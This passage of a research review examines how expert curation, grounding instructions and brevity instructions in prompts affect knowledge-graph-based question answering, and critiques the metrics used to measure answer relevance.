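In DR.KNOWS, an expert also narrowed the choice of facts before any patient's note arrived. Its graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies with 4.5 million concepts and 15 million links of 270 types. A physician on the team kept the 107 types most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of", and removed the rest. Like the fixed filters in KG-RAG, this selection applies to every question, so a link of a removed type can't enter any prompt, however well it matches a patient's symptoms.

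The experts had less control over the prompt's wording. A computer scientist wrote three prompts, and the medical side of the team wrote two. ChatGPT and machine translation then produced paraphrases, and Gao and colleagues chose the version with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The chosen version was a paraphrase of a medical expert's prompt and began "Imagine you are a medical professional equipped with a knowledge graph".

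Low perplexity means the wording is predictable to the model, which doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. The main results give each model's best score across all prompt styles, so they can't show whether the physicians' wording worked better than the computer scientist's.

A much shorter list controls the prompts in Banf and Kuhn (2025), *Tripartite-GraphRAG via Plugin Ontologies*. The researchers drew up 27 concepts by hand, covering diseases, symptoms, medication and risk factors. The system uses them as follows:

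1. GPT-4o-mini goes through six heart-disease guidelines passage by passage. For each concept, it extracts whatever the passage contains about it.
2. It does the same with the patient's record.
3. For each concept in the record, a program compares the patient's finding with the guideline extracts on that concept. It keeps roughly the most similar tenth.
4. If a passage supplied one of these extracts, the program applies a lower cutoff to the passage's extracts on the patient's other concepts.
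5. The prompt lists the findings one at a time, each followed by its guideline extracts.

For a record that mentioned home blood pressure readings of 170–180/90, the system found both relevant guideline statements, while an ordinary passage search found at most one. Across three fictitious patients, whose records mentioned 11 of the concepts on average, the system's prompts covered about 8 concepts in 1,500 to 5,500 tokens. The passage search covered 4 to 6 in 3,000 to 31,000 tokens.

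Banf and Kuhn call their evaluation "primarily anecdotal" and the manual curation a bottleneck. Another problem is that the measure counts only concepts from the curated list. If the curators had forgotten kidney disease, guideline advice about it could not enter the prompt, but the score would not drop.

In a third medical system, people fixed nearly every step in advance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, built an ontology and, from it, a graph with 23 entity types and 38 relation types. They also wrote the database queries beforehand. The model, DeepSeek-Flash, only works out what a question is about, and a program puts the names into a prewritten query on a topic such as dosage or side effects. The answer must follow a set format and use only the retrieved facts. Prewritten queries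 avoid the errors that models sometimes make when writing their own, but the system has no query for a kind of question that nobody foresaw.

Three clinical experts rated answers to 80 questions without knowing which version had produced them:

| Measure | DeepSeek-Flash alone | With the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 2.42 | 3.11 |
| Answers with unsupported statements | 11 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

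The full system did better on all three measures, but the researchers had written the questions from the same publications they used to build the graph. The system also added the graph, the queries, the rules and the answer format together. The team acknowledges that it did not test them separately, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

### Can a model do the expert's part?

Language models already draft some of what experts used to write. In a later Siegen project, Abu-Rasheed, Jumbo and colleagues had GPT-4o extract topics and sub-topics from the slides and recordings of two university courses (*LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Completion for Curriculum and Domain Modelling*, 2025). Teachers made the final decision on what entered the graph. Three lecturers checked 1,197 items and found 89% to 100% correct, depending on the course and the type of item.

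In an earlier attempt, GPT-4o wrongly listed subjects that came up only in students' questions or that the lecturer had only announced for later in the course. The team then added rules for handling recordings and defined "topic" (an abstract concept taught in the session) and "sub-topic" in the prompt. The team gives no error rate for the first attempt, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The lecturers checked only a random sample of the similarity links between topics, since a large graph would have too many to review.

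Models seem weaker at designing an ontology than at filling one in. In *CQ4OE* (2026), nine models drafted ontologies from lists of questions that each ontology should be able to answer. They recovered the right terms more reliably than the structure connecting them. At the college, a model might list "course" and "topic" correctly but get the rules for linking them wrong.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the replacement of experts' work with a program's. Seven models answered 210 questions about proteins by writing queries for part of the UniProt database. In one condition, the prompt included the ontology that UniProt's experts had published. In another, it included one that a program had derived by counting which types and relations occur together in the data. Both ontologies were written as text in the same layout.

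| Model | No ontology | Experts' ontology | Ontology derived from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

Accuracy averaged 2.1 points lower with the experts' ontology than with the derived one. More than half of that gap comes from Gemma, and the difference did not reappear on a second database, Rhea. The derived ontology was at least as good here, but not reliably better. Which ontology the model received mattered much less than whether it needed one at all. Either version roughly tripled Gemma's score, while the two Claude models were already right about 95% of the time without an ontology.

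Two of the models were also tested with an ontology that Claude Opus 5.5 had written from a summary of the data for less than a dollar. Both got their highest scores with it, 97.5% for Sonnet and 81.9% for Qwen3.8. But Claude's drafts varied. When Orzechowski and colleagues used three of them to check queries for errors, one wrongly flagged 1.2% of the correct queries and another 29.4%, so someone would still need to test a draft before relying on it.

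The experts' ontologies may have performed poorly partly because a published ontology doesn't always match its own data. UniProt's, for example, declares that one property takes floating-point numbers, although all 139 of its values are integers. The derived and model-written ontologies also depended on experts, since both summarized data that experts had already curated.

Another kind of test removes human guidance without replacing it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Knowledge Infrastructure for Domain-Specific Data Asset Discovery*, describe a system that finds the right dataset among thousands at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. Its documentation includes notes on when each dataset is suitable and when it isn't. With both kinds of note, the right dataset was among the top ten results for 96.6% of questions. This fell to 48.6% without the notes on suitable uses and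 to 71.6% without the notes on unsuitable uses.

These effects are large, and the second suggests that it is worth recording what a source should not be used for. But the measurements show only whether the system found the dataset, not whether a model then answered correctly. At the company, a model also drafts about 45 updates a month, and an expert approves or rejects each one because automatic updates in early trials caused errors that were hard to undo.

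There is some evidence that adding definitions to a prompt does not always help. In *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026), models solved mathematics problems with formal definitions added to their prompts. Accuracy rose when the system retrieved relevant definitions and fell when it didn't. The experiment did not test whether it matters if an expert chooses the definitions.

No published experiment appears to remove only the experts' definitions, rules or template while keeping the question, the graph facts and the model the same. This would be easy to test with a prompt like the reconstructed one above. Researchers could delete the educators' lines one at a time and have teachers rate the answers without knowing which lines were missing.

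## What difference do instructions about using the facts make?

A grounding instruction can restrict the model to the supplied facts or invite it to add its own knowledge. Canedo tested a strict prompt, which told models to answer "using only the provided facts", and a permissive prompt, which told them to use the information "along with your own knowledge".

Suppose the model's training data included the college's website, which mentions Carla Ruiz, the Statistics I teacher missing from the graph. If a user asks who teaches the course, the model should answer only "Ben Okoro" under the strict prompt. The permissive prompt lets it add Ruiz's name, but also lets it add a made-up one.

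A strict prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses the term "hard grounding" for systems that require each claim to be supported, cited, revised or withheld. It notes that this makes answers easier to audit but may leave more questions unanswered.

### With no facts in the prompt

To see how closely models follow the strict instruction, Canedo replaced the facts with the sentence "No facts are available". Answer F1 was 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 when models could use their own knowledge. A reworded strict prompt scored even lower, at 0.019. The models evidently knew some of the answers and held them back. (The paper calls the 0.299 condition permissive, but it actually used a third prompt, which asked models to answer "to the best of your knowledge".)

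The low score doesn't necessarily mean the model did badly. A model that replies that it has no facts to answer from has followed the prompt, but that reply scores zero on F1, the same as a wrong answer. Developers of a hospital system may want that reply when a search finds nothing.

### How a graph came to look harmful

The instruction's effect was large enough to produce a false finding, which Canedo later retracted. Canedo originally tested all six models with the facts under the strict prompt and without them under the "best of your knowledge" prompt. The facts appeared to help with one-hop and two-hop questions but to hurt on questions with more hops, which Canedo first took as evidence that graph facts written as text interfere with multi-hop reasoning.

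But the comparison had changed two things at once, because only the prompt with facts instructed the models not to use their own knowledge. This is an easy mistake because "use only the provided facts" seems pointless in a prompt without any, so a researcher may delete the instruction along with the facts.

The table shows how much F1 changed when facts were added, depending on the prompts compared. "Free" means the "best of your knowledge" prompt.

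| Prompt with facts | Prompt without facts | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Free (retracted comparison) | Gain | Gain | −0.082 | −0.338 |
| Strict | Strict | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |
| Permissive | Free | +0.699 | +0.234 | +0.061 | −0.120 |

When both sides of the comparison used the strict prompt, the facts clearly helped at one, two and three hops. The four-hop result is inconclusive because it is based on only 12 questions.

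Matching the prompts removes the error, but it also makes the baseline very weak. Without facts, the strictly instructed models scored at most 0.061, because the prompt had forbidden them to answer from memory. The second row therefore shows that models use the facts, but not whether a system with a graph beats the same model answering from memory. The third row is closer to that comparison, and at four hops the models scored higher without the graph (0.545) than with it (0.425). Only four of those 12 subgraphs contained the full answer, and the prompts still differed, so Canedo leaves open whether the facts did any harm.

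### The cost of strictness when the facts are right

For a working system, the more important question is how much the strict instruction lowers accuracy when the prompt contains the right facts. Canedo tested this too, and got opposite results from the same replies.

The strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:". The permissive prompt set no format, so models usually replied to it in prose. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and used a fallback method if it couldn't find one. It can easily score "Answer: Ben Okoro", but may need the fallback for "Students take Statistics I first, and Ben Okoro teaches it".

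The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower in F1 than the permissive prompt with the fallback on, but 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, so collecting more replies would not resolve the conflict. The fallback recovered 76 replies, all from the permissive prompt. Turning it off penalizes those replies for their format, but leaving it on scores the two prompts by different methods. Canedo therefore gives no estimate of the strict prompt's effect on F1.

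With the fallback on, strict instructions seemed to lower scores most, by 0.127, on questions that models could mostly answer without a graph. With the fallback off, the drop on those questions was only 0.024, too small to distinguish from zero. It is therefore doubtful that strict instructions do the most harm when models already know the answer.

Canedo's proposed remedy includes asking for the same format under both instructions. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with text passages instead of graph facts. Its strict instruction told the model to treat the passages as "the primary source of truth", even if they "appear mistaken". Its soft instruction told the model to "prefer your own knowledge" if the passages conflicted with well-known facts.

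Zhou and colleagues gave 15 models correct passages and copies in which one changed statement supported a wrong answer. With the false copies, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any documents. These are the averages for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Models | Accuracy with correct passages, strict / soft | Misled by false passages, strict / soft |
|---|---|---|
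| Seven hosted models, such as GPT-5.6 | 90.2% / 90.3% | 21.9% / 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 79.0% / 78.5% | 37.0% / 24.5% |
| Four models trained as search agents | 83.2% / 83.3% | 48.0% / 37.6% |

With correct passages, the instruction made almost no difference on average, though results for individual models shifted by several points in either direction. With false passages, models were misled more often under the strict instruction, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points across three question sets. This is unsurprising, since that instruction was to follow even documents that looked wrong. The effect didn't depend on one exact wording. When Zhou and colleagues tested two models with two paraphrases of each instruction, the gap stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points.

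In a separate test with two 8-billion-parameter models, stricter reliance on the documents did not clearly correct more of the models' own mistakes, so there was no clear benefit to offset that risk. The share of correct answers replaced by false ones rose by 14.0 and 9.7 points.

This is the best available evidence on Canedo's open question, but it covers only part of it. "Primary source" is a weaker restriction than "only". Also, every correct passage contained the answer, whereas a graph's facts can all be true and still leave out the one needed to answer the question.

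### When the graph is incomplete

A biological system called scHilda provides a test with an incomplete graph. Biologists can measure which genes are active in single cells, group similar cells into clusters and label each cluster with a cell type. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *scHilda*, had a language model do the labeling from ten marker genes, whose activity helps to identify a cluster. Their graph contains 23,280 genes, 3,795 biological pathways and 3,129 cell types, joined by more than 370,000 links. The system works in three stages:

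1. The model proposes three broad cell types from its own knowledge.
2. A program fetches the graph's evidence on all three, and the model chooses one.
3. The program fetches the part of the graph about that type's subtypes, about 150 entities and 230 links on average, and the model chooses the final label.

A label scores 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is a close relative of the correct type and 0 if it belongs to a different lineage. Across eight datasets, with OpenAI's o3 as the model, scHilda scored on average 0.049 higher than GPTCelltype, which uses a model without a graph, and 0.038 higher than CellTypeAgent, which checks the model's answers against a database afterward. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of its instructions.

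Li and colleagues then compared three instructions. The standard prompt tells the model to treat the graph's evidence as a reference that may be flawed. A second version required the decision to "be based on the evidence from the knowledge graph", and a third told the model to "trust your expert judgment" when its judgment and the evidence conflicted. The standard prompt did best. The paper describes the drops with the other two prompts as significant but shows their sizes only in a chart, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

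Two clusters show how the other instructions failed. The first was early-stage B cells, and the model recognized two genes typical of that stage. The graph had pathway evidence only for B cells in general, so under the graph-first instruction the model chose the broader label. The second was natural killer cells, for which the graph had correct evidence. When told to trust its own judgment, the model relied on a single gene and chose a type of T cell instead.

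More graph evidence did not always help either. When Li and colleagues added direct links between genes and cell types from two widely trusted databases, performance fell. For one cluster of T cells, the graph returned four such links to natural killer cells and two to T cells, and the model chose the cell type with more links.

The strict instruction keeps out whatever the graph doesn't support, so it blocks correct answers, such as a cell type, along with invented ones, such as a teacher. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) describes the same dilemma for multi-hop questions, where missing links make a search unreliable but asking a model to supply them risks invented evidence. Its system predicts likely missing entities from patterns in the graph and has the model choose among them. This keeps the model from inventing links freely, but the predicted links can still be wrong.

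By default, some software tells the model to use only the supplied facts. In GraphRAG, a package for answering questions over a whole collection of documents, developers have to switch on the use of outside knowledge. The *global search* documentation page warns that doing so "may increase hallucinations".

The more a model already knows about a subject, the more correct knowledge a strict prompt can block. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, added facts from a public medical graph to exam questions, and accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points. When the facts were invented, so that no model could have learned them in training, the same system raised accuracy from chance level to nearly 100%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a strict prompt makes most sense for private data such as the college's timetable, where a model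 without the facts could only guess. A strict prompt is more likely to suppress something true in a field that the model knows well and the graph covers poorly.

A compromise would be to allow outside knowledge but have the model label it, as in "Ben Okoro (from the graph) and Carla Ruiz (not in the graph)". Neither Canedo nor Zhou and colleagues tested such a prompt. It would also depend on the model labeling its sources correctly.

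### Citing evidence first and working step by step

Canedo's strict prompt asked for the answer and then the supporting triples. Asking for the triples first raised faithfulness by 0.028 and lowered answer F1 by 0.021. Canedo concludes that better grounding did not improve reasoning. Both changes are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Putting the triples first could still suit a system whose users check the citations, but there is no sign that it makes the answers more accurate.

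The evidence a model cites also needs checking, even when its answer is correct. For one cluster of monocytes, a kind of white blood cell, scHilda's model gave the correct label but justified it with genes that weren't in its input. Removing the explanations from scHilda's output barely changed its accuracy.

Canedo also tried adding "think step by step, follow connections one hop at a time" to the prompt. F1 fell by 0.020 at two hops, 0.043 at three and 0.031 at four. A pilot with two models had suggested a gain at two hops, but it disappeared when all six models were tested. Canedo attributes the drop to errors accumulating from step to step. The instruction may also have been redundant for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which already reason before they reply.

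Dividing the facts among steps did not help either. When each step received only its own correct triples and the previous step's answer, F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model received the whole subgraph at once.

### Asking for only what the question needs

A strict grounding instruction does not rule out irrelevant content. The earlier reply "Ben Okoro. Statistics I covers probability." complies with it because the prompt supplied both facts. Excluding the second sentence requires a separate instruction about which facts to include.

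Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, tested several such instructions on 12 models, without graph facts. They first labelled the text of 500 ordinary replies by hand. About 42% of it was the minimal answer, 21% was additional helpful information and 18% was irrelevant. The rest was explanations, repetition and pleasantries. The irrelevant share varied greatly by model and was especially high for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, so 18% is a poor guide to current systems.

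The instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened replies by about 60%, compared with about 38% for "Answer briefly". It also gave the largest improvement in ROUGE-L F1, which measures how closely the wording of a reply matches a reference answer. Much of that improvement may come from the shorter length, since the reference answers were short and extra words lower the score. When Poddar and colleagues marked up new replies from one model, Gemma-2-9B, they classified nearly all the text as minimal answer.

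The instruction can also cut too much. When asked to convert 29 centimeters to meters, Gemma output "0.29" under the minimal instruction and "0.29 m" under "Answer briefly". In other tests, telling it to leave out conversational remarks sometimes also removed useful explanations. A minimal answer would not work for the recommended-course explanations described earlier, because teachers wanted reasons as well as facts.

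*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures excess length by comparing each reply's length with that of the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. This method works only for questions where people agree a short answer is enough, and it does not distinguish useful extra sentences from pointless ones.

Developers of graph systems already use such instructions. Gao and Metaxas ask for a final answer "as concise as possible without unnecessary explanations" and give the model a separate field for its reasoning. Canedo's strict prompt requires a short phrase or a list. The wording was a fixed part of both prompts, so neither study measured how much irrelevant content it removed.

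## Does graph context reduce irrelevant content in answers?

Graph facts probably help some answers stay relevant to the question, but the evidence is weak because most experiments measured something other than relevance, such as word overlap with a reference text or the number of true statements in a reply.

### What the measures detect

ROUGE compares an answer with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote, by counting the words they share. In its simplest version, ROUGE-1, with $m$ for the number of shared words:

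$$P = \frac{m}{\text{words in the answer}} \qquad R = \frac{m}{\text{words in the reference}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Irrelevant words make the answer longer without adding many matches, so they tend to lower the precision, $P$. Leaving out content that is in the reference lowers the recall, $R$. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighboring words rather than single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

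Suppose a student asks why Statistics I is on the recommended path, and the reference answer is "This course teaches the probability you need for Machine Learning." The three answers below have ten words each, like the reference, so each answer's precision equals its recall.

| Answer | Fault | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Students study chance here, which they use in Machine Learning." | None | 2 | 0.2 |
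| "This course has the same exam week as Machine Learning." | Irrelevant | 5 | 0.5 |
| "This course teaches the geometry you need for Machine Learning." | Wrong | 9 | 0.9 |

All three faults can affect a ROUGE score, but the score doesn't show which fault is present. ROUGE also penalizes relevant text that is worded differently from the reference, so the only good answer, a paraphrase, gets the lowest score.

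Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from a set of sentence pairs in *Do LLMs Understand Context?*. One sentence reports that Renzo Furlan beat Thomas Johansson in a tennis final, and the other swaps the two names. The pair scored a perfect 1.00 on ROUGE-1 because both sentences use the same words. Measures that compare embeddings did little better, with scores of 0.98 on BERTScore and 0.99 on sentence-T5.

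Ragas, an open-source package for testing retrieval systems, has an answer-relevancy score that needs no reference text. A language model reads the answer and writes some questions that it could be answering, three by default. An embedding model then compares each of these, $q_i$, with the real question, $q$:

$$\text{answer relevancy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{q}_i)$$

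Suppose the question is "Who teaches Statistics I?" and the answer is "Ben Okoro teaches Statistics I, which covers probability". From that answer, the model might write "Who teaches Statistics I?", "What does Statistics I cover?" and "Who teaches the course on probability?" With made-up cosines of 1.00, 0.60 and 0.80, the score is their mean, 0.80. Without the remark about probability, all three questions would probably be about the teacher, and the score would be closer to 1.

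This score is meant to detect irrelevant content and misses the other two faults. The wrong answer "Ana Lind teaches Statistics I" leads to the same question as the right answer, so it gets a near-perfect score. The calculation also doesn't check whether the supplied facts support the answer. None of the experiments below used this score.

A language model can also grade each answer against a written criterion. The wording of the criterion determines which faults the grade detects, and the name of a score can be misleading.

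People can check for any of the three faults, but only if the rating form has a separate question for each. The form in the DR.KNOWS study covered invented and irrelevant facts in a single question. An overall quality rating is even harder to interpret, since four points out of five could reflect an error, an unneeded sentence or dull writing.

### The Siegen experiment

Rasheed and colleagues make the most direct claim that graph context reduces irrelevant text. Their prompt for explaining course recommendations combined graph facts with guidance from educators. To test it, they collected 52 texts in which people had explained the content of 10 recommended learning paths. For each text, GPT-4 (a preview version from November 2023) wrote one explanation with the context and one without. The researchers fixed the length of the explanations because a longer one has more chances to match the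 human text. They then used four versions of ROUGE to compare both explanations with the human text.

The explanations with context had higher precision, recall and F1. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The higher precision and higher recall are also a single finding. For any one reference, precision is the number of shared words divided by the explanation's length, and recall is the same number divided by the reference's length. The explanations with and without context are about the same length, so if one score rises, the other must rise too.

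Rasheed and colleagues checked the explanations with a domain expert and found none that were wrong or misleading, with or without the context. They concluded that the text that didn't match the reference must be irrelevant, and that GPT-4 had therefore written considerably more irrelevant text without the context.

This conclusion leaves out paraphrase. Divide the $L$ words of an explanation into $M$ words that match the reference, $W$ wrong words, $I$ irrelevant words and $D$ words that are relevant but different from the reference:

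$$L = M + W + I + D$$

The expert check sets $W$ to zero, so $I + D = L - M$. A lower overlap therefore means that $I + D$ is larger, but $I$ alone may not be. Suppose two explanations have 100 words each. The one written with the context has 50 words that match the reference, and 20 of its other 50 are relevant. The one written without the context has 30 words that match, and 40 of its other 70 are relevant. Both contain 30 irrelevant words, even though their overlap differs.

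This is a practical concern because the reference texts came from descriptions and reflections that people had written into the metadata of the learning materials. The context in the prompt also came from metadata: the titles and descriptions of linked materials. The paper doesn't specify whether the prompt included any of the reference texts, but even if it didn't, descriptions of related courses are likely to share vocabulary. If the prompt described a linked course with the words "fit and test models", GPT-4 could copy that phrase and match a reference that used it. Without the context, it might make the same point in its own words and score lower.

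The comparison also changed more than the graph facts. The paper's definition of context includes the role the model should play and the definitions of terms, both influenced by experts, and the version without context presumably lacked these too. To separate the effect of the experts' guidance from that of the graph facts, researchers could compare four prompts: one with only the guidance, one with only the facts, one with both and one with neither. People could then mark irrelevant sentences without knowing which prompt produced them.

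The user study gives more direct evidence because it doesn't depend on word overlap. Eight learners and five domain experts rated the quality of the explanations with context at 4.7 out of 5 and reported that these contained less irrelevant text. But the paper gives no rating for the explanations without context to compare with the 4.7. It also doesn't report how much less irrelevant text the participants noticed, or whether they knew which version they were reading. Rasheed and colleagues describe the small samples as enough for a proof of concept.

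The group's other studies don't isolate the effect of the graph either. Nine people rated the answer quality of the chatbot by Abu-Rasheed and colleagues at 4.4, but they only saw a version that used the graph. The team planned a larger test, but it was meant to compare conversations with single explanations.

In *Integrating Learning Context and Explainability in Educational Recommender Systems* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Siegen, nursing staff at two homes for the elderly tried a complete system that recommended learning paths and explained them. The thesis reports that the method can improve learners' satisfaction and outcomes. This result covers both the recommendations and the explanations, so it doesn't show whether graph facts made the explanations more relevant.

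### Open-ended answers in OKGQA

A larger experiment used questions that need a paragraph to answer, such as why Nixon resigned or how the leadership styles of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates differ. For *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 850 such questions about entities in DBpedia. They later expanded the set, called OKGQA, to 2,050 questions.

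For each question, the team collected the DBpedia facts within two hops of the entities it named, an average of 8,213 links. A program then removed entities only weakly connected to those in the question, leaving about 152 links. The system selected separate triples, paths or one connected subgraph from these links, using prizes and costs as in G-Retriever. Five models answered the questions, including GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

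GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on four criteria, with relevant Wikipedia pages as background. The names of two of them are confusing:

- "Context relevance" is the degree to which an answer uses relevant information from the background pages. An answer could score well by including a lot from Wikipedia that nobody asked for.
- "Correctness" is how clearly and specifically the answer responds to the question. The instructions to the grader describe a good answer as one that stays focused, so this score comes closer to relevance in the usual sense.

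The other two criteria were how thoroughly the answer covered the question and how well it helped the reader understand the topic. Two further measures, FActScore and SAFE, tested for false statements by splitting each answer into single claims. FActScore checks the claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE checks them using Google searches.

These are some of the results for GPT-4o, in percent:

| What GPT-4o received | "Context relevance" | "Correctness" | FActScore |
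|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 68.1 | 60.4 | 55.3 |
| The question, with repeated reasoning | 75.8 | 66.6 | 53.2 |
| Triples | 74.6 | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| Paths | 78.7 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| A subgraph | 80.8 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| A subgraph, with repeated reasoning | 82.9 | 73.6 | 75.4 |

"Repeated reasoning" means the model reasoned step by step several times and the system used the most consistent result. The "correctness" score rose by about 11 points for each of the five models when the prompt included a subgraph. This is the best numerical evidence here that graph facts make answers more focused.

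However, repeated reasoning without graph facts raised the same score by 6 points, slightly more than adding triples did. When GPT-4o already reasoned this way, adding triples raised the score by less than one point (67.3 against 66.6), although adding a subgraph still raised it by 7. Much of the gain in focus therefore didn't require a graph. But repeated reasoning lowered FActScore by about two points, while every kind of graph facts raised it by at least 17.

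With a subgraph, GPT-4o's four grades also rose by similar amounts, between 11 and 13 points each. Coverage and focus rose by the same amount, even though an answer that covers more ground might lose some focus. The grader may have given better answers higher marks on everything without really separating the criteria.

Sui and colleagues had three experts rate answers to 100 questions, and the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the automatic grades. Other language models used as graders also agreed closely with GPT-4o-mini. Both results support the grades as a measure of overall quality, but neither is reported separately for the "correctness" score, so they can't establish that this score detects irrelevant content.

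The grading also has a problem similar to the one in the Siegen experiment. DBpedia draws on Wikipedia, and the grader had Wikipedia pages as background, so facts from DBpedia would bring an answer closer to those pages even if they did not make it more focused. This affects "context relevance" most directly, but the grader was also instructed to consider the background pages for the other three criteria.

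Sui and colleagues also deliberately damaged the graph by deleting links, redirecting them or changing their relations. After they altered half the links, answers based on triples or paths had lower FActScores than answers from step-by-step reasoning without a graph. Answers based on subgraphs were less affected. The test measured only false statements, so it doesn't show how a damaged graph affects relevance.

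### Replies to reviews and questions about pizza

Two smaller studies also report better answers with graph or ontology facts. Neither measured relevance, though people sometimes read such results as evidence about it.

*Knowledge Injection to Counter Large Language Model (LLM) Hallucination* (Martino, Iannelli and Truong, 2023) tested models that reply to customers' online reviews of shops and other business locations. The team, at the software company Yext, fine-tuned two versions of a small model, bloom-560m, on about 35,000 reviews with replies by human agents. One version received only the review, with its author and rating, while the other also received facts from a graph about the location and the brand. Experts then counted the correct and incorrect statements in the replies, such as names, addresses and phone numbers.

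| Average per reply | Review only (64 replies) | With graph facts (78 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 0.61 | 1.86 |
| Incorrect statements | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| All statements | 0.84 | 2.05 |

The number of correct statements tripled. The drop in incorrect statements is much less certain, because the averages imply only about 15 of them in each group. The share of statements that were incorrect fell from 27% to 9%, mostly because the replies contained many more correct ones.

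The experts counted a statement as correct unless the graph contradicted it, so the count of correct statements includes any that the graph neither confirmed nor ruled out. The count also doesn't measure relevance. If a customer complains that the soup was cold and the reply gives the restaurant's address and website, the experts would count two correct statements, even though the customer has just eaten there and may have no use for either.

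Martino and colleagues also had experts grade 94 replies from each of two models on a three-point scale. The fine-tuned model with graph facts averaged 2.14, while OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 averaged 1.80. But text-davinci-003 had neither the facts nor the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on thousands of replies by human agents could explain the better grades even without the graph.

The second study, *Beyond Statistical Parroting* by Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, came out of a 2025 summer school. The team put an entire pizza ontology into the prompt, with 100 classes, such as types of pizza and topping, and 800 formal statements about them. Two people answered 60 questions from the ontology, and GPT-4o merged their answers into one reference answer per question. The team dropped nine flawed questions, leaving 51.

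Six models answered under three conditions: with the question alone, with an added instruction to focus strictly on pizza, and with the ontology. The score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference, multiplied by 100. The last column shows the scores with the ontology written as RDF/XML.

| Model | Question alone | With topic instruction | With ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
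| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 40.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.5 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 44.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 45.4 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 |

Telling the model to keep to the topic raised scores by 1.3 points at most, probably because the questions were already about pizza. The ontology raised the scores of the four larger models by 9 to 15 points but lowered the smallest model's score. Babaei Giglou and colleagues suggest that small models can't pick out the few statements that matter from a whole ontology.

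(The format mattered too. With the ontology in another notation, OWL Functional Syntax, Llama-3.3-70B scored only 39.7, worse than with no ontology. RDF/XML was the best choice for all four larger models, although it did worst in Canedo's test of formats. The pizza ontology has readable names such as "hasTopping", which may be why.)

The paper presents these gains as a reduction in hallucination, but both false answers and true answers with extra sentences can lower a similarity score. The reference answers also follow the ontology closely. When the question is which pizzas have both onion and pepper toppings, the expected answer is Pollo Ad Astra, Sloppy Giuseppe and Cajun. A model without the ontology might name a real pizza with both toppings and still score lower. The study therefore mainly shows that models can use an ontology to give the answers it contains.

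The paper's own results also give reason to distrust the score. Babaei Giglou and colleagues checked how often their two human annotators agreed. A similarity measure found agreement on 48% of the questions, while GPT-4o, which read the answers along with the ontology, found agreement on 76%. The team concluded that similarity often misses agreement between complex answers, but still used it to score the models.

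### When the facts add detail nobody asked for

Supplied facts can also lead a model to include irrelevant details. In the earlier example from Baek and colleagues, GPT-3 only had to name the place where Alex Chilton died, but it added the date and cause of his death from the supplied triples.

The reply without any triples also added a cause and a date, so these additions can't simply be blamed on the triples. It said that Chilton had died in a car accident on February 10, 1979. Both details are false, and the reply didn't name a place. In this case, the triples made the answer more relevant because it now included the place the user had asked for.

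The triples determined which details appeared in the answer. When Baek and colleagues replaced them with false ones, in which Chilton died of pancreatic cancer in Los Angeles on September 1, 2000, GPT-3 repeated the place, cause and date. In a system with reliable facts, the added details would therefore probably be true, which makes it harder to notice that they are irrelevant.

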